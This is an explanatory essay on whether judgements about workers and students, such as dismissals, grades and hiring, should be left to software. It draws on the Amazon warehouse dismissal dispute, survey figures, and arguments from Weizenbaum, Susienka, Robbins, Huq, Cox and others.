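# Decisions that AI must not make alone, such as assessing workers and students

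## What it means to keep a decision for a person

Employers, schools and universities decide whom to hire, what to pay them, whether to keep them on and what mark an essay deserves. Software now contributes to many of these judgements and makes some of them. Many people believe that certain judgements should stay with a person however well the software performs, and some legislatures have written versions of that idea into law. A limit that no expected benefit may override is called a red line. The red line discussed here concerns evaluative decisions, meaning judgements of a person's merit, conduct or ability that change what happens to them. It is hard to draw because software can shape a decision in many ways without making it.

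A dispute over dismissals at Amazon shows the difficulty. On 4 September 2018 a lawyer for the company wrote to the National Labor Relations Board, a US government agency that hears workers' complaints against employers, about a man who had lost his job at an Amazon warehouse. The letter became public in April 2019 through Lecher's (2019) report for the technology site The Verge, *Amazon letter shows company uses an automated system to monitor & terminate employees*. Amazon's software tracked how fast each employee worked, and according to the lawyer it generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors" (quoted from The Verge's report in The Week's *Amazon's productivity monitoring system is reportedly making employees feel like robots*). CBS News reported that about 300 full-time workers at one Baltimore warehouse, roughly a tenth of the workforce there, lost their jobs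 for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018.

Amazon gave two answers that are somewhat hard to reconcile. KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot* recounts that the company called it "absolutely not true" that an automatic system dismissed anyone, blamed the lawyer for the error and promised to correct the record with the board. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), citing The Verge's report, gives the other answer, that supervisors could override the process. But if software starts a dismissal and a supervisor may stop it, the software dismisses people whenever no supervisor steps in. Even in the lawyer's account, managers asked each day about absences from the work station, such as bathroom breaks, and could stop a warning if the answer satisfied them. We would need to know how often supervisors stopped dismissals, and on what grounds, to tell who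 was really deciding.

According to the lawyer, a machine alone decided the dismissals, and they took effect without a person weighing the case. Laws often call such decisions "solely automated". According to Amazon, there was human review, which means that a person checks the machine's output before or after it takes effect. This check can be a mere formality, as when a supervisor rubber-stamps a list of dismissals by approving them all without looking into any. A supervisor who does look may still follow the software when other evidence shows it to be wrong, a tendency that psychologists call automation bias. Algorithmic management is the broader use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate or discipline work. Profiling, a term from data-protection law, is any automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work.

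### From gathering facts to deciding alone

At least six arrangements lie between a system that dismisses people on its own and a manager who relies on memory and a notebook. The examples below are simple illustrations.

| What the machine does | At work | At school or university |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gathers facts | Logs the minutes in which a warehouse worker's scanner sits idle | Records which students log in and hand in work |
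| Scores | Rates the tone of a call-centre worker's calls | Gives an essay a provisional mark for the teacher to consider |
| Ranks | Sorts 400 job applicants by predicted fit | Puts scholarship applicants in order |
| Recommends | Proposes a written warning | Proposes that a student repeat a course |
| Decides, subject to a veto | Issues a dismissal unless a supervisor stops it | Records a grade unless the teacher changes it by Friday |
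| Decides alone | Closes a courier's account with nobody looking at the case | Fails a candidate in an online test that no examiner reads |

A person has the last word whether software recommends a decision or makes it subject to a veto, but the two arrangements have different results when that person does nothing. If a supervisor is too busy to review a dismissal, the worker keeps the job if the software only recommended the dismissal, but loses it if the software issued the dismissal subject to the supervisor's veto. Amazon's override, as the company described it, is a veto.

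A tool's place in the table also depends on what the organisation does with its output. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, report that 81.3% of the people they surveyed in British telecoms and finance call centres work under constant voice recording, typically with software that rates the sentiment of the conversation. Union representatives told them that these scores can change a worker's variable pay by up to 40%. A score is an aid when a team leader reads it before a conversation about someone's work, but when it goes straight into a pay formula, it sets part of that month's wages without anyone having to make a decision. Similarly, if a recruiter interviews only the top ten of 400 applicants ranked by software, the ranking has rejected the other 390, however carefully the recruiter chooses among the ten.

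Whether a product "decides" can depend on how the buyer uses it. A developer can sell the same scoring tool to one employer who treats the scores as one opinion among several and to another who lets them trigger warnings to workers. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer is the "provider" and the employer, school or other user is the "deployer". *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) lists allocating tasks, setting shifts, assessing performance, influencing pay and recommending disciplinary measures among the jobs that employers increasingly give to algorithms. A single firm may give its software different powers over these jobs, letting it set shifts outright but only advise on discipline.

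### What makes a decision evaluative

A decision is evaluative when it rests on a judgement of how good someone's work, conduct or ability is. It is consequential when it affects something that matters to the person, such as pay, a job or a qualification. A decision can be one without the other. A program that puts a nurse on Tuesday's night shift to fill a gap in the rota changes the nurse's week without judging the nurse. A program that comments on a draft essay judges the work, but its comments do not lead to a grade. Teachers call this formative assessment, which only helps the student learn, as opposed to summative assessment, which counts towards a grade or qualification. The case for a red line is strongest when a decision is both evaluative and consequential.

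People can disagree about how much judgement it takes to dismiss someone for low output. Evil HR Lady's *Amazon Fires Hundreds Via Computer Algorithm. I'm Okay With That* (2019), a column by a human-resources commentator, defended Amazon's system on the ground that warehouse productivity is objective. Technology can count packed boxes in real time, whereas ideas in marketing are hard to count. This seems right about the counting, but someone still has to decide whether an injury or a jammed conveyor belt excuses a slow hour. Amazon sent managers onto the floor to ask about such things. Someone also had to choose the quota, which meant judging how much work an employer may fairly expect.

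In education, the same contrast separates multiple-choice tests from essays. Marking a multiple-choice sheet takes no judgement, because the examiners made their judgements for all candidates in advance, when they wrote the questions and fixed the answer key. The scanner compares pencil marks with the key, and anyone who doubts the total can repeat the comparison by hand. An essay marker has to decide what a criterion such as "well argued" means for a particular essay, which may be good in a way that nobody foresaw when writing the criteria. Two competent markers can disagree without either having made a mistake. Teachers seem to recognise the difference. Education Week (2024) reported that many were wary of handing grading to AI, especially for assignments that call for subjective decisions about students' writing or ideas.

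A scanned entrance examination can settle far more of a person's future than one essay in an ordinary week of term, yet hardly anyone campaigns against the scanner, so the stakes do not explain this contrast. People who object to machine grading are probably concerned with who does the judging, and whether they do it in advance by a rule that everyone can inspect or afresh in each case, rather than with automation itself. Amazon's system involved both kinds of judgment. The quota was set in advance, like an answer key, but an excuse for an absence had to be read and judged individually, like an essay.

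### How common such tools are

The most recent European figures on employers come from a Flash Eurobarometer, a short opinion poll for the EU institutions, which the European Commission published on 14 October 2026. It covered small and medium-sized firms and "mid-caps", the next size up. Of these firms, 42% use AI or algorithmic management and another 21% plan to, according to EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026).

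The poll figure closest to the subject of evaluative decisions is the 36% who named monitoring performance and productivity. EUbusiness presents it as a share of all the firms interviewed, while The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) presents it as a share of the firms that already use the tools. The first reading cannot be right, because 47% named customer service in answer to the same question and only 42% of all the firms use the tools at all. About 15% of the firms in the poll therefore monitor performance with such software. The 42% also includes many firms that use the tools for customers or deliveries and not for evaluative decisions.

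When asked who decides, 90% of firms said that people do, and only 2% of decisions were fully automated. This is only somewhat reassuring, because employers were describing themselves, and a firm could truthfully say that people decide under any arrangement in the table except the last. Amazon, which is much too large for this poll, said something very similar in 2019. Of the firms polled, 49% said they do not trust AI or automated systems for decisions about staff.

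Workers report more algorithmic management than firms do. The Commission's research service surveyed over 70,000 workers across the EU in 2024 and 2025, and Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI* reports that algorithmic management affects about a quarter of them. About 37% said their employer tracks their working hours. The two surveys do not contradict each other, because one counts firms and the other counts workers, their definitions differ, and the poll of firms left out the largest employers, where a single system can cover thousands of staff.

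Teachers have taken up AI quickly, but few use it for marking. More than 9,000 teachers in English state schools answered the National Education Union's *State of education* survey in February 2026. About 76% used AI tools in their daily work, up from 53% a year earlier, while 7% used them for marking. Among secondary teachers, the share marking with AI had risen from 6% to 10%. Bett Brasil reports a similar figure of 8% from another British survey.

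Universities may be even more cautious, judging by one in Canada. The University of British Columbia surveyed its teaching staff in February and March 2026 and reports that 288 of the 489 who answered used generative AI for teaching. Only 7% of those 288 graded with it, which is about 20 people, or 4% of all respondents. Grading with AI was also uncommon in an older and much wider survey. The OECD's *Teaching for today's world* reports that in 2024 about one in three teachers across the mostly rich OECD countries had used AI at work. Education International's *Using Artificial Intelligence* adds that 26% of the teachers who used it assessed or marked student work with it, which is roughly one in ten of all teachers.

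These numbers probably understate how much AI is used to judge students. In the survey that Bett Brasil describes, 39% used AI to draft student reports, which are evaluations even when they include no mark. At British Columbia, 18% of AI users drafted feedback with it. Surveys of teachers also miss tests that examining bodies mark by computer, since no teacher chose the tool.

When the choice is left to teachers, they often make it without guidance. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* (Ash and Senseman) reports on a Gallup survey of 2,069 American public-school teachers, conducted in February and March 2026. About 58% had no guidance on using AI for grading and feedback. Of those who had guidance on grading, 36% said it encouraged the use of AI, 10% said it discouraged it, and the rest said it did neither. Even so, grading was the task for which schools most often discouraged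 AI.

### Four views

Four views compete over what should follow.

- A person must make certain judgements about another person, even where a machine would make them more accurately.
- Institutions owe people the better decision, and it matters who or what makes it only so far as that affects how good the decision is.
- The law should forbid decisions by machine alone when they seriously affect someone, and leave machines free to help.
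- The law should grade its demands by risk, as the EU AI Act does: it bans a few uses outright and allows others, the "high-risk" systems, only if they meet set requirements.

The first two are claims about what is right and the last two about what the law should do, so a person can consistently hold one of each. Someone who cares only about good decisions might want a ban on decisions by machine alone if human reviewers catch many errors. The same ban might seem too weak to someone who thinks a person must decide, because it would let a person approve the machine's decisions without examining them.

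Part of the disagreement is over a moral question that measurement cannot settle: whether a worker is wronged when a machine dismisses them, even if the assessment is accurate and the reason is good. The rest is over questions that people can investigate. These include how well machines judge workers and students compared with managers and teachers, and whether human reviewers change outcomes or just approve them. It is also unclear whether anyone can draw a workable line between helping and deciding, since a score in a pay formula or a ranked list of applicants can settle a case before a person has looked at it.

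## The view that a person must decide, however accurate the machine

Suppose that Amazon's warehouse software made no mistakes. It would allow for every injury and every jammed conveyor belt, and it would dismiss only people whom a fair and well-informed manager would also have dismissed. Some philosophers and legal scholars think that even then a machine should not make certain judgements. Their reasons cannot depend on the software making mistakes, as many common complaints about AI do.

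### Complaints that better models could answer

Biased training data, invented facts and hidden reasoning are good reasons to keep today's software away from some decisions, but only until engineers fix these faults. Hidden reasoning may be the hardest to fix. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, ranks the objection that opaque machines cannot explain their decisions among the strongest arguments for human decision-makers, and people who raise it say the opacity is unavoidable. If researchers learn to read a model's reasoning reliably, this objection will no longer hold either.

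The claim that moral judgement takes a human upbringing is harder to classify. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?*, DeVita grants that errors, bias and opacity may be temporary, but argues that a machine would still lack the moral knowledge people gain by living among others. DeVita's main example is a hospital after a large road accident, where too few doctors must weigh each patient's injuries, age and likely complications, and keep revising their choices as things change. DeVita is answering the philosophers Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, who think developers could train a system for difficult moral choices by giving it ethical rules, adding survey data on what people consider relevant in, say, choosing who gets a kidney, and correcting the data for bias. DeVita replies that the mixture of fact and morality is too complex to compute.

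This amounts to a prediction that machines will choose badly. If a machine chose as well as experienced doctors over thousands of cases, its lack of an upbringing would not have harmed the patients, and DeVita would need another reason to exclude it.

### Weizenbaum on compassion and calculation

In the 1970s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, gave a reason that does not depend on the machine's accuracy. He had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist's first interview with a patient. Angus (1979), in *Wisdom and Machines*, recounts that Weizenbaum saw ELIZA as the solution to a limited problem, but many people thought it had solved the general problem of getting computers to understand language. Weizenbaum then published *Computer Power and Human Reason* in 1976. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, described the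 book's subject as the immorality of using computers for tasks that only humans ought to do. Weizenbaum did not deny that AI was possible (University of St Andrews, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, teaching notes).

*Computer Power and Human Reason* separates deciding from choosing, according to a summary from the Social Science Research Council. It describes deciding as a computation that someone can ultimately program, and choosing as a product of judgement, which also takes in emotions and other things outside mathematics.

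1. Important decisions about people call for compassion and wisdom as well as correct calculation.
2. Computers will always lack compassion and wisdom, however well they calculate.
3. Therefore nobody should let a computer make those decisions.

Weizenbaum criticized what he called the "imperialism of instrumental reason", the habit of treating every question as one about the best means to an end. In an example from the St Andrews notes, scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam did not think moral opposition was enough, so they suggested the widespread use of landmines instead. A firm's managers could similarly compare the accuracy of two dismissal systems without ever asking whether they should dismiss people for slowness at all.

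However, human officials often decide without sympathy too. A head office can cut 300 jobs from a spreadsheet without anyone there picturing any of the workers. Some institutions deliberately exclude compassion. Examining bodies, for example, often hide candidates' names from markers so that no feeling about a candidate, kind or unkind, can affect the mark. Compassion has a place after a fail, such as in letting a bereaved student resit the paper, but the argument's first premise is doubtful for the marking itself. It is also doubtful in hiring, where kindness to one applicant disadvantages another. It is most plausible for a dismissal, because a manager can ask what the worker has been going through and decide to wait.

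A defender of Weizenbaum could answer that a cold manager has failed to do something people can do, and that the worker can reproach the manager for it, whereas reproaching a machine is pointless. This seems right, but it makes the argument depend more on what the worker is entitled to demand than on what the decider feels.

### Dignity and moral weight

Susienka's article *Bearing the Moral Weight* (*Philosophy of AI*, 2026) starts from that demand. Susienka argues that in some cases a machine's decision is itself an injustice, even if human experts agree that the decision is right. The central idea is recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's 1977 term for the respect people deserve simply because they are moral agents. Darwall contrasted it with appraisal respect, which people earn by their merits.

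1. Every person has a claim to recognition respect.
2. When a decision goes to the core of someone's life, this respect requires a moral agent to "bear the moral weight", which means endorsing the decision for this particular person in full awareness of what it will do to them.
3. An AI system cannot do this, because it has no self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability.
4. Therefore leaving such a decision to an AI system denies the person respect, even when the decision is correct.

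Susienka sees a second harm to the people who hand the decision over. Judges who pass sentence themselves have to face what the law does to a defendant, so they keep asking whether the law is right. They can lose that habit if they only report a machine's output. Citizens who leave more and more decisions to machines can also lose the sense that their society is theirs to run.

Better models would not obviously remove these harms. Susienka doubts that AI agents will become capable of taking moral responsibility, and adds that even if they did, they would not have the obligations that people have to one another. Susienka also objects to judging people by their postcode or by the record of others like them, and this objection does depend on how a system works. It fits a program that predicts which applicants will stay in a job, but a program that marks essays assesses the candidate's own work,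 and Amazon's software tracked each worker's own pace.

Susienka's examples are a life sentence and a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment. The interests that matter most are "life and liberty interests" in the abstract, and liberty, health and relationships in the conclusion. Anyone who applies the argument to work or school has to extend it. It is strong in the original cases because a great deal is at stake and the decider already has duties to the person, as a doctor has to a patient.

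The argument that a person must decide, however accurate the machine, is stronger for dismissing someone who has worked for an employer for years than for dismissing a courier who joined a delivery app two weeks ago and also works for two others. The employer has duties to the long-serving worker, who may lose their home or, in the United States, their health insurance.

Failed exams vary more. A teacher who fails a pupil after teaching them all year has the kind of relationship that Susienka describes, while the marker of a national exam is a stranger who sees a candidate number. The stakes also vary, since one candidate can retake the paper in the autumn while another has used up the last attempt at a medical licence. Grades raise a further difficulty because they are appraisals, and nobody has a right to a favourable one. A low mark from a machine is a judgement of the essay and need not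 deny the writer's equal moral status.

The argument hardly applies to a rejected job application. The firm has no earlier relationship with the applicant, who is usually no worse off than before applying. The stakes would be much higher if most firms in a trade used the same screening tool, because it could shut someone out of the whole trade. Even then, none of those firms would have the kind of relationship with the applicant that a doctor has with a patient.

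Even where the argument applies, this kind of respect can lead to more unjust decisions. Suppose that managers wrongly dismiss five workers in every thousand and a machine wrongly dismisses two. If managers stay in charge, three more workers in every thousand lose their jobs unjustly so that everyone can have a human decision, and those three might reasonably have preferred the machine. Susienka accepts something close to this, allowing that people who have suffered biased treatment might want a machine to decide, and that a society might conclude that a machine is its best option, all things considered. Susienka would use public deliberation to settle which decisions to protect. The argument therefore provides a strong moral reason for human decisions, but it allows exceptions and so does not establish a red line.

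### Judges who could be judged

The American legal scholars Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) derive a similar conclusion from democracy in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*. They expect the usual defence of human judgement, that people catch errors machines miss, to "wear thin" as technology improves, and they propose a different one.

1. In a democracy, those who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgement themselves, so that the roles could always be reversed.
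2. A machine cannot stand trial or serve a sentence.
3. Therefore a machine should not sit in judgement on people, even if it makes fewer mistakes.

Their model is the criminal jury. Jurors can look at the defendant and think that they might have been on trial themselves, and this makes the verdict an act of self-government. The authors joke that the legal system will be ready for robot judges once it has robot defendants.

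Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, gives what is probably the best reply. Role reversal is a formal ideal that matters because of the substantive ends it serves, and AI judges might serve those ends in other ways. For example, judges who could themselves be tried have a motive not to make the law harsher than they could bear. A machine has no such motive, but a legislature could cap the sentences it may impose. Role reversal might therefore be necessary only while the judges are human.

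In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez argue that role reversal makes mercy possible, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that mercy could not be automated even in principle. A program could let off one offender in ten at random, or every offender with a sick child, but mercy seems to be neither a lottery nor a rule. It is less clear that an offender who goes free under a humane rule has lost anything by not receiving mercy.

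Mercy is fairly appropriate when deciding whether to dismiss a worker, since managers do give second chances. But it is a poor fit for marking, because a mark that a teacher raises out of pity no longer shows how good the essay was.

The democratic premise is hard to apply to private employers. A line manager who dismisses someone can usually be dismissed under the same procedure, but the owner of a small factory cannot, and hardly anyone thinks this makes the owner's dismissals illegitimate. Teachers were once students and recruiters were once applicants, which may give them some sympathy for the people they judge, but most of them no longer face the same judgement themselves.

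The case is stronger for public authorities. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) proposes a "non-delegable core" of governing decisions that officials may not hand to algorithms, however capable the algorithms are. The core covers decisions that determine fundamental rights, exercise coercive power, have irreversible consequences or need moral judgement in context. Each requires a person who is present in the act of deciding and accountable for the decision. Under this principle, a state school could let software mark a spelling test but could not let it decide whether to expel a child, because expulsion requires moral judgement about that particular child.

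### Describing and evaluating

In *Meaningful human control over opaque machines*, the philosopher of technology Scott Robbins (2020) bases what a machine may decide on the type of output it produces. He distinguishes three types, using the example of a program that classifies images. The program could give a description, such as a man and a black bag. It could call the man "bad", which philosophers call a thin evaluative term because it gives a verdict with almost no description. Or it could call him "suspicious", a thick evaluative term that combines a verdict with a description, such as a solitary person loitering in a ski mask. Robbins would let the machine report "loitering" and "solitary" but leave "suspicious" to a person.

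1. To apply an evaluative term is to take a position on how the world ought to be.
2. When an opaque machine applies such a term, it also settles which facts count for or against someone, and nobody can check how.
3. People should keep control over which facts count.
4. Therefore machines should describe, and people should evaluate.

At work, then, software could report that a scanner lay unused for forty minutes but could not label the worker unreliable. At school, it could report that an essay cites two sources and considers no objections, but not that the essay is weak. Unlike the arguments from dignity and democracy, this one applies equally well to a dismissal, a failed exam and a rejected application, because each rests on a verdict. One harm Robbins has in mind comes from hiring, where Amazon abandoned a recruiting tool that showed bias against women.

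The argument may rule out too much. A spell-checker marks a word as wrong, an email filter marks a message as junk, and an automated writing tutor flags a paragraph as unclear. These are all evaluations, and few people want to forbid them. Robbins (2021), in the doctoral dissertation *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism*, suggests restricting only evaluations with morally significant consequences, such as surveillance or detention of a suspect who may be innocent. This would allow the spell-checker, but someone would have to decide how serious the consequences must be, and the distinction between describing and evaluating would no longer be enough to determine what a machine may do.

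The distinction between description and judgement is also not always clear. "Loitering" is supposed to be descriptive, but people use it for someone they think has no good reason to be there. A man waiting outside a school for his daughter is not loitering. Workplace software has the same problem when it logs "idle time" for someone who was helping a colleague. Even neutral facts can amount to a verdict if the software reports only the unfavourable ones.

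Robbins returned to the subject in *What machines shouldn't do* (2025), which gives four reasons for keeping evaluation away from machines. These reasons do not all depend on the state of the technology in the same way.

- *Nobody can measure how well a machine evaluates.* This does not depend on present defects, but it seems to apply to people as well. If there is no fact about what an essay deserves, nobody can say how accurate a teacher is either.
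- *Machines lack the moral agency that evaluation requires.* Better performance would not change this, and the reason is as strong or as weak as the third premise of Susienka's argument.
- *Machines should not be in a position to change our values.* If a marking program favours essays that announce their structure in the first paragraph, students will learn to write them, and after some years teachers may sincerely think that good essays begin that way. This worry grows as models improve, because people will have more reason to defer to them.
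- *We judge an evaluation by the considerations behind it, and contemporary AI cannot supply them.* This depends on present defects. A language model will already write a paragraph of reasons for a mark when a teacher asks for one. Whether those reasons produced the mark is another matter, but researchers can hope to find out.

The third reason is the most distinctive. It applies more to education than to dismissals, because schools exist partly to pass on a sense of what good work is. It counts against letting one program set the standard for everyone, but much less against a teacher using software to apply a standard the teacher chose.

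### Someone has to answer for it

People who have lost a job or failed a course usually want to know who decided and why. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) reports that most of those who have considered the question think that machines cannot be moral agents, and so a human must always be responsible for acting on what machines produce. The fear is a "responsibility gap", in which a machine does something serious and no human can fairly take the blame. The argument that a human must decide adds a premise about what people may expect.

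1. Someone whom a decision seriously harms has a claim to an answer from whoever is responsible for it.
2. A machine cannot be responsible for anything.
3. If a machine decides alone, no person has made the judgement that needs an answer.
4. Therefore a person must make the decision.

An employer can reply that the firm is responsible for the machine's decision, as companies already are for much that no single employee decided. If a dismissal is unlawful, the firm pays the compensation, whether the fault lay with a manager, a badly written policy or a program. Universities likewise answer for marks calculated by a formula that combines modules, though nobody weighs up each student's total. On this view the third premise is true but harmless, because the person who needs an answer can get it from the institution.

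*The Decision No One Authored* argues that tracing an outcome to a person closes only what it calls the attributive gap. An answerability gap remains if that person never exercised judgement over the decision's "evaluative frame", presumably the standards by which the decision counts as a good one. Holding that person responsible is closer to scapegoating. Fluent software makes the answerability gap more likely, because a manager who receives a well-written dismissal letter, complete with reasons, has full power to reject it but may sign it without thinking it through.

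This is a good reply to a firm that bought a scoring tool and never examined how it works. It is weaker against a firm whose directors set the quota, decided which excuses should count, tested the system on old cases and are prepared to defend the results. They have judged the frame in advance, for everyone at once. If that is enough, the argument requires people to write and defend the rules, but not to decide each case. To conclude that a person must decide each case, its defenders would have to show that the harmed person is entitled to have someone consider them individually, which is Susienka's argument.

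How much the answer must contain also varies with the task. The AI ethicist Joanna Bryson, quoted by Willison (2025), gives the example of a judge, who cannot base a decision on a model's approximation of past cases the judge has never seen, but may use a system that finds real, documented cases. For Bryson, the right kind of AI depends partly on how essential human responsibility is to the job. A worker dismissed for misconduct has been accused of something, and needs a person who can explain the accusation and withdraw it. A candidate who fails an exam needs to know what was wrong with the script and how to get it marked again. Rejected job applicants have the weakest claim to an answer in practice, since human recruiters often give them no reasons.

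The same argument counts against some human decisions. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), a paper on organisations in which machine evaluation has become cheap, says that formal accountability gives little assurance if the accountable person cannot see the grounds for a decision or has no effective power to intervene. A supervisor in that position may only take the blame. If the supervisor signs a dismissal without access to the worker's records or the authority to stop it, the worker can complain to a named person, but nobody can answer for the decision.

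## The view that people are owed the better decision, whoever makes it

If managers wrongly dismiss more workers than a machine would, some people lose their jobs for no good reason when an employer keeps the managers in charge. Supporters of the better-decision view think those people have a stronger complaint than someone who merely dislikes dealing with a machine.

The legal scholar Aziz Huq gives the fullest defence of this view in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He examines the reasons people offer for such a right and concludes that none justifies it in general. The article covers government decisions, chiefly on welfare, bail and sentencing. Much of it applies to large employers and examining bodies, which also make thousands of similar decisions and keep records of past ones.

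### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Every machine decision involves people, because people choose the data, set the goal and test the results. A right to some human involvement would therefore add nothing. Huq takes the right to a human decision to mean that a person must exercise judgement after the machine has classified someone, and asks why judgement at that late stage should matter so much.

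Accuracy would be a good reason to require human decisions if people made fewer mistakes than machines. Huq argues that machines often make fewer mistakes overall on tasks both can do, though whether this is true of judging workers and students would have to be measured. American courts also treat accuracy as a property of a whole procedure. For example, they convict people on proof "beyond a reasonable doubt", which means accepting that some innocent people will go to prison.

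People may also want to take part in a decision even if they cannot change it. Huq doubts that a human decision respects them more. An overworked official may rank a claimant in minutes, air their failings and take a dislike to them, so a program might be less humiliating. This is a fair point about how people feel, but it does not answer Susienka, who thinks a machine's decision can wrong someone even if they do not feel humiliated.

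The hardest case for Huq is that of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman described in a book by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Taylor could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake, and nobody found the error until a conscientious person looked into it. Huq asks what would happen if everyone refused by a machine could appeal to a person. Wealthier and better-educated people would probably appeal more often, and some people with no valid claim would lie. Reviewers could not reliably tell who was honest, so they would correct some mistakes and add others. Huq compares this with what happened after 2005, when the US Supreme Court stopped requiring federal judges to follow sentencing guidelines that worked like a simple algorithm. The differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled. Huq would spend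 the money on repairing the system instead of reviewing individual cases.

But some appeals are much easier to check than others. An official can compare a name and date of birth with the record without much judgement, and a liar gains little from asking for this check. Reviewers who reconsider whether an essay is well argued, or whether a worker tried hard enough, are much more likely to add their own errors. An institution could therefore let everyone correct the facts about themselves without offering everyone a fresh judgement, and this would have given Taylor the remedy she needed.

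Other objections concern how a machine decides. One is that it gives no reasons. Huq answers that governments often act without giving any, and that a program's designers had reasons when they built it. Another is that a machine treats people as members of a group. Huq finds nothing wrong with this when the task is to predict something, but is less sure when it is to establish what someone did.

Huq adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith to explain the difference. A laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. The owner, who is out, infers that the screen is blue, while a friend walks past and sees that it is. Only the friend's belief would have changed if the screen had been another colour. Penalties deter people only if the penalties are based on evidence like the friend's, because someone whom a statistical profile will condemn anyway gains nothing by behaving well.

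Huq thinks this objection matters little for governments, which mostly use such software to predict. It matters more at work and at school, where a dismissal for theft or a finding that a student cheated depends on a claim about what someone has done. A program that accuses a cashier because cashiers with similar shift patterns have often stolen uses evidence like the owner's, but one that checks the till against the camera footage does not. The objection is therefore to the kind of evidence, and it applies equally to a manager who suspects a cashier on the same grounds.

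Finally, Huq considers effects on society at large. Human decisions slow the use of state power, guard against excessive faith in software and let legal rules develop. Machine learning may also shift power towards whoever owns the data. Huq shares some of these concerns but thinks an individual right is a poor remedy, because scattered people rarely manage to use their rights against a powerful organisation. Audits, or direct limits on concentrated power, would do more.

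Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the usual industry standards. It should also comply with due process, privacy and equality, though Huq leaves most of the detail for later work.

Huq limits this right to decisions that machines are suited to make, and the exceptions are large. Machines should not decide where data are scarce or where there is nothing well defined to predict. One example is software that rates teachers, since there is no good measure of what a teacher contributes. Huq also excludes decisions with an ethical component. Whether a quota was fair, or whether a sick child excuses a week of lateness, is an ethical question, so Huq's argument would leave many dismissals to people. Huq did not expect machines to be able to decide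 such questions in the foreseeable future. Cox points out that language models can now imitate moral reasoning, which makes it unclear how long this exception will last.

In *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese restated Huq's conclusion as a right to better decisions, whether by humans or machines. Coglianese expects calls for human decisions may eventually fade, and people may in some cases demand machine decisions instead. Some claimants wait years for an overloaded agency to decide, and many might prefer a quick automated answer. Coglianese also cites eBay's automated tool for disputes between buyers and sellers. Customers who used it are apparently more inclined to return to the site than customers who never had a dispute.

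The prediction is plausible for small claims and routine benefits. But the eBay example is weak evidence about dismissals or failed exams, because a dispute over a parcel involves no judgement of anyone's ability and the customer can shop elsewhere.

### When nobody is sure which decision is better

A teacher may know every fact about a late essay, including that the student's mother was in hospital, and still be unsure whether the mark should reflect anything but the work. Philosophers call this normative uncertainty, not knowing what one ought to do even when the facts are clear. Cox argues that it weakens both the case for human decisions and the case for machine decisions.

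Normative uncertainty, which means not knowing what to want, is easy to confuse with two other problems. One is disagreement about what to do, but someone deciding alone can be uncertain too. The other is the value-alignment problem, which is the difficulty engineers have in making a machine pursue the goal they intend. Cox illustrates the value-alignment problem with a children's programme in which the children tell a robot to make sure they never have to clean their playroom again, and it puts them in the trash. The children knew what they wanted but gave the robot bad instructions.

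Cox invents a lawsuit to show how this affects explanations. A runaway driverless car is heading for a crowded junction, and a bystander hacks into it and makes it swerve, knowing that it will hit a cyclist. The cyclist sues, and the judge is torn equally between two legal theories. Under one, the emergency is a complete defence, while under the other it is no defence for someone who used one person as a mere means of saving others. Each theory implies that the answer is obvious and that deciding the other way would be a serious mistake.

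A judge who finds the two theories equally likely to be right, and the stakes equal, can rationally toss a coin. But an opinion that mentioned the coin would be wrong under both theories, since both hold that the case is clear. The judge should therefore give only the winning theory's reasons in the opinion, even though the coin decided the case. Cox argues that the opinion's reasons also differ from what decided the case when the odds are uneven and the judge uses a more sophisticated method than a coin.

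If people object to machine judges because a machine's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer, they have to accept that a conscientious human judge can have the same fault. Cox's argument does not assume that judges are biased or dishonest.

It is less convincing for managers and teachers. A judge's stated reasons are part of the ruling and can be legally wrong. But a manager can tell a worker that the decision was close, and a teacher can say that an essay was on the borderline, without making the dismissal or the mark less correct. Employers and schools can therefore be more candid than Cox's judge, and people can reasonably expect them to be.

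Normative uncertainty is as much a problem for Huq's view, because a right to the better decision is of little use when nobody is sure what "better" means. Developers could program the standard they find most plausible, but Cox calls this irrational because it ignores how bad each possible mistake would be.

For example, suppose an employer is 90% sure that missing the quota for three months justifies dismissal whatever the cause, but sees a 10% chance that it is a grave wrong to dismiss someone slowed by illness. Suppose also that wrongly keeping a worker does 1 unit of harm and wrongly dismissing a sick one does 20. Keeping the sick worker then has an expected harm of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and dismissing them has an expected harm of 0.1 × 20 = 2. The employer should keep the worker, but software that follows only the more likely view would always dismiss them.

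One could answer that the software should contain both views and do this sum itself. Cox replies that rival moral theories may have no common scale on which to compare 1 with 20, and that nobody has a general solution to this problem. Cox also describes research on machines that treat their own goals as uncertain and ask people before acting. The argument is therefore against fixing one standard in advance, and a human-resources department can do that without a computer by using a rigid points system.

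Cox would rather ask about the "scope of choice", meaning how many cases to settle at once. It makes sense for drivers to decide in advance never to swerve for a squirrel, because they won't have time to think when one appears. Courts, by contrast, exist partly to decide hard cases as they arise. By the same reasoning, an exam board has grounds to set one marking scheme for all candidates, since they compete with one another and need equal treatment. Dismissals are fewer and their circumstances vary more, so an employer has more reason to decide them one at a time.

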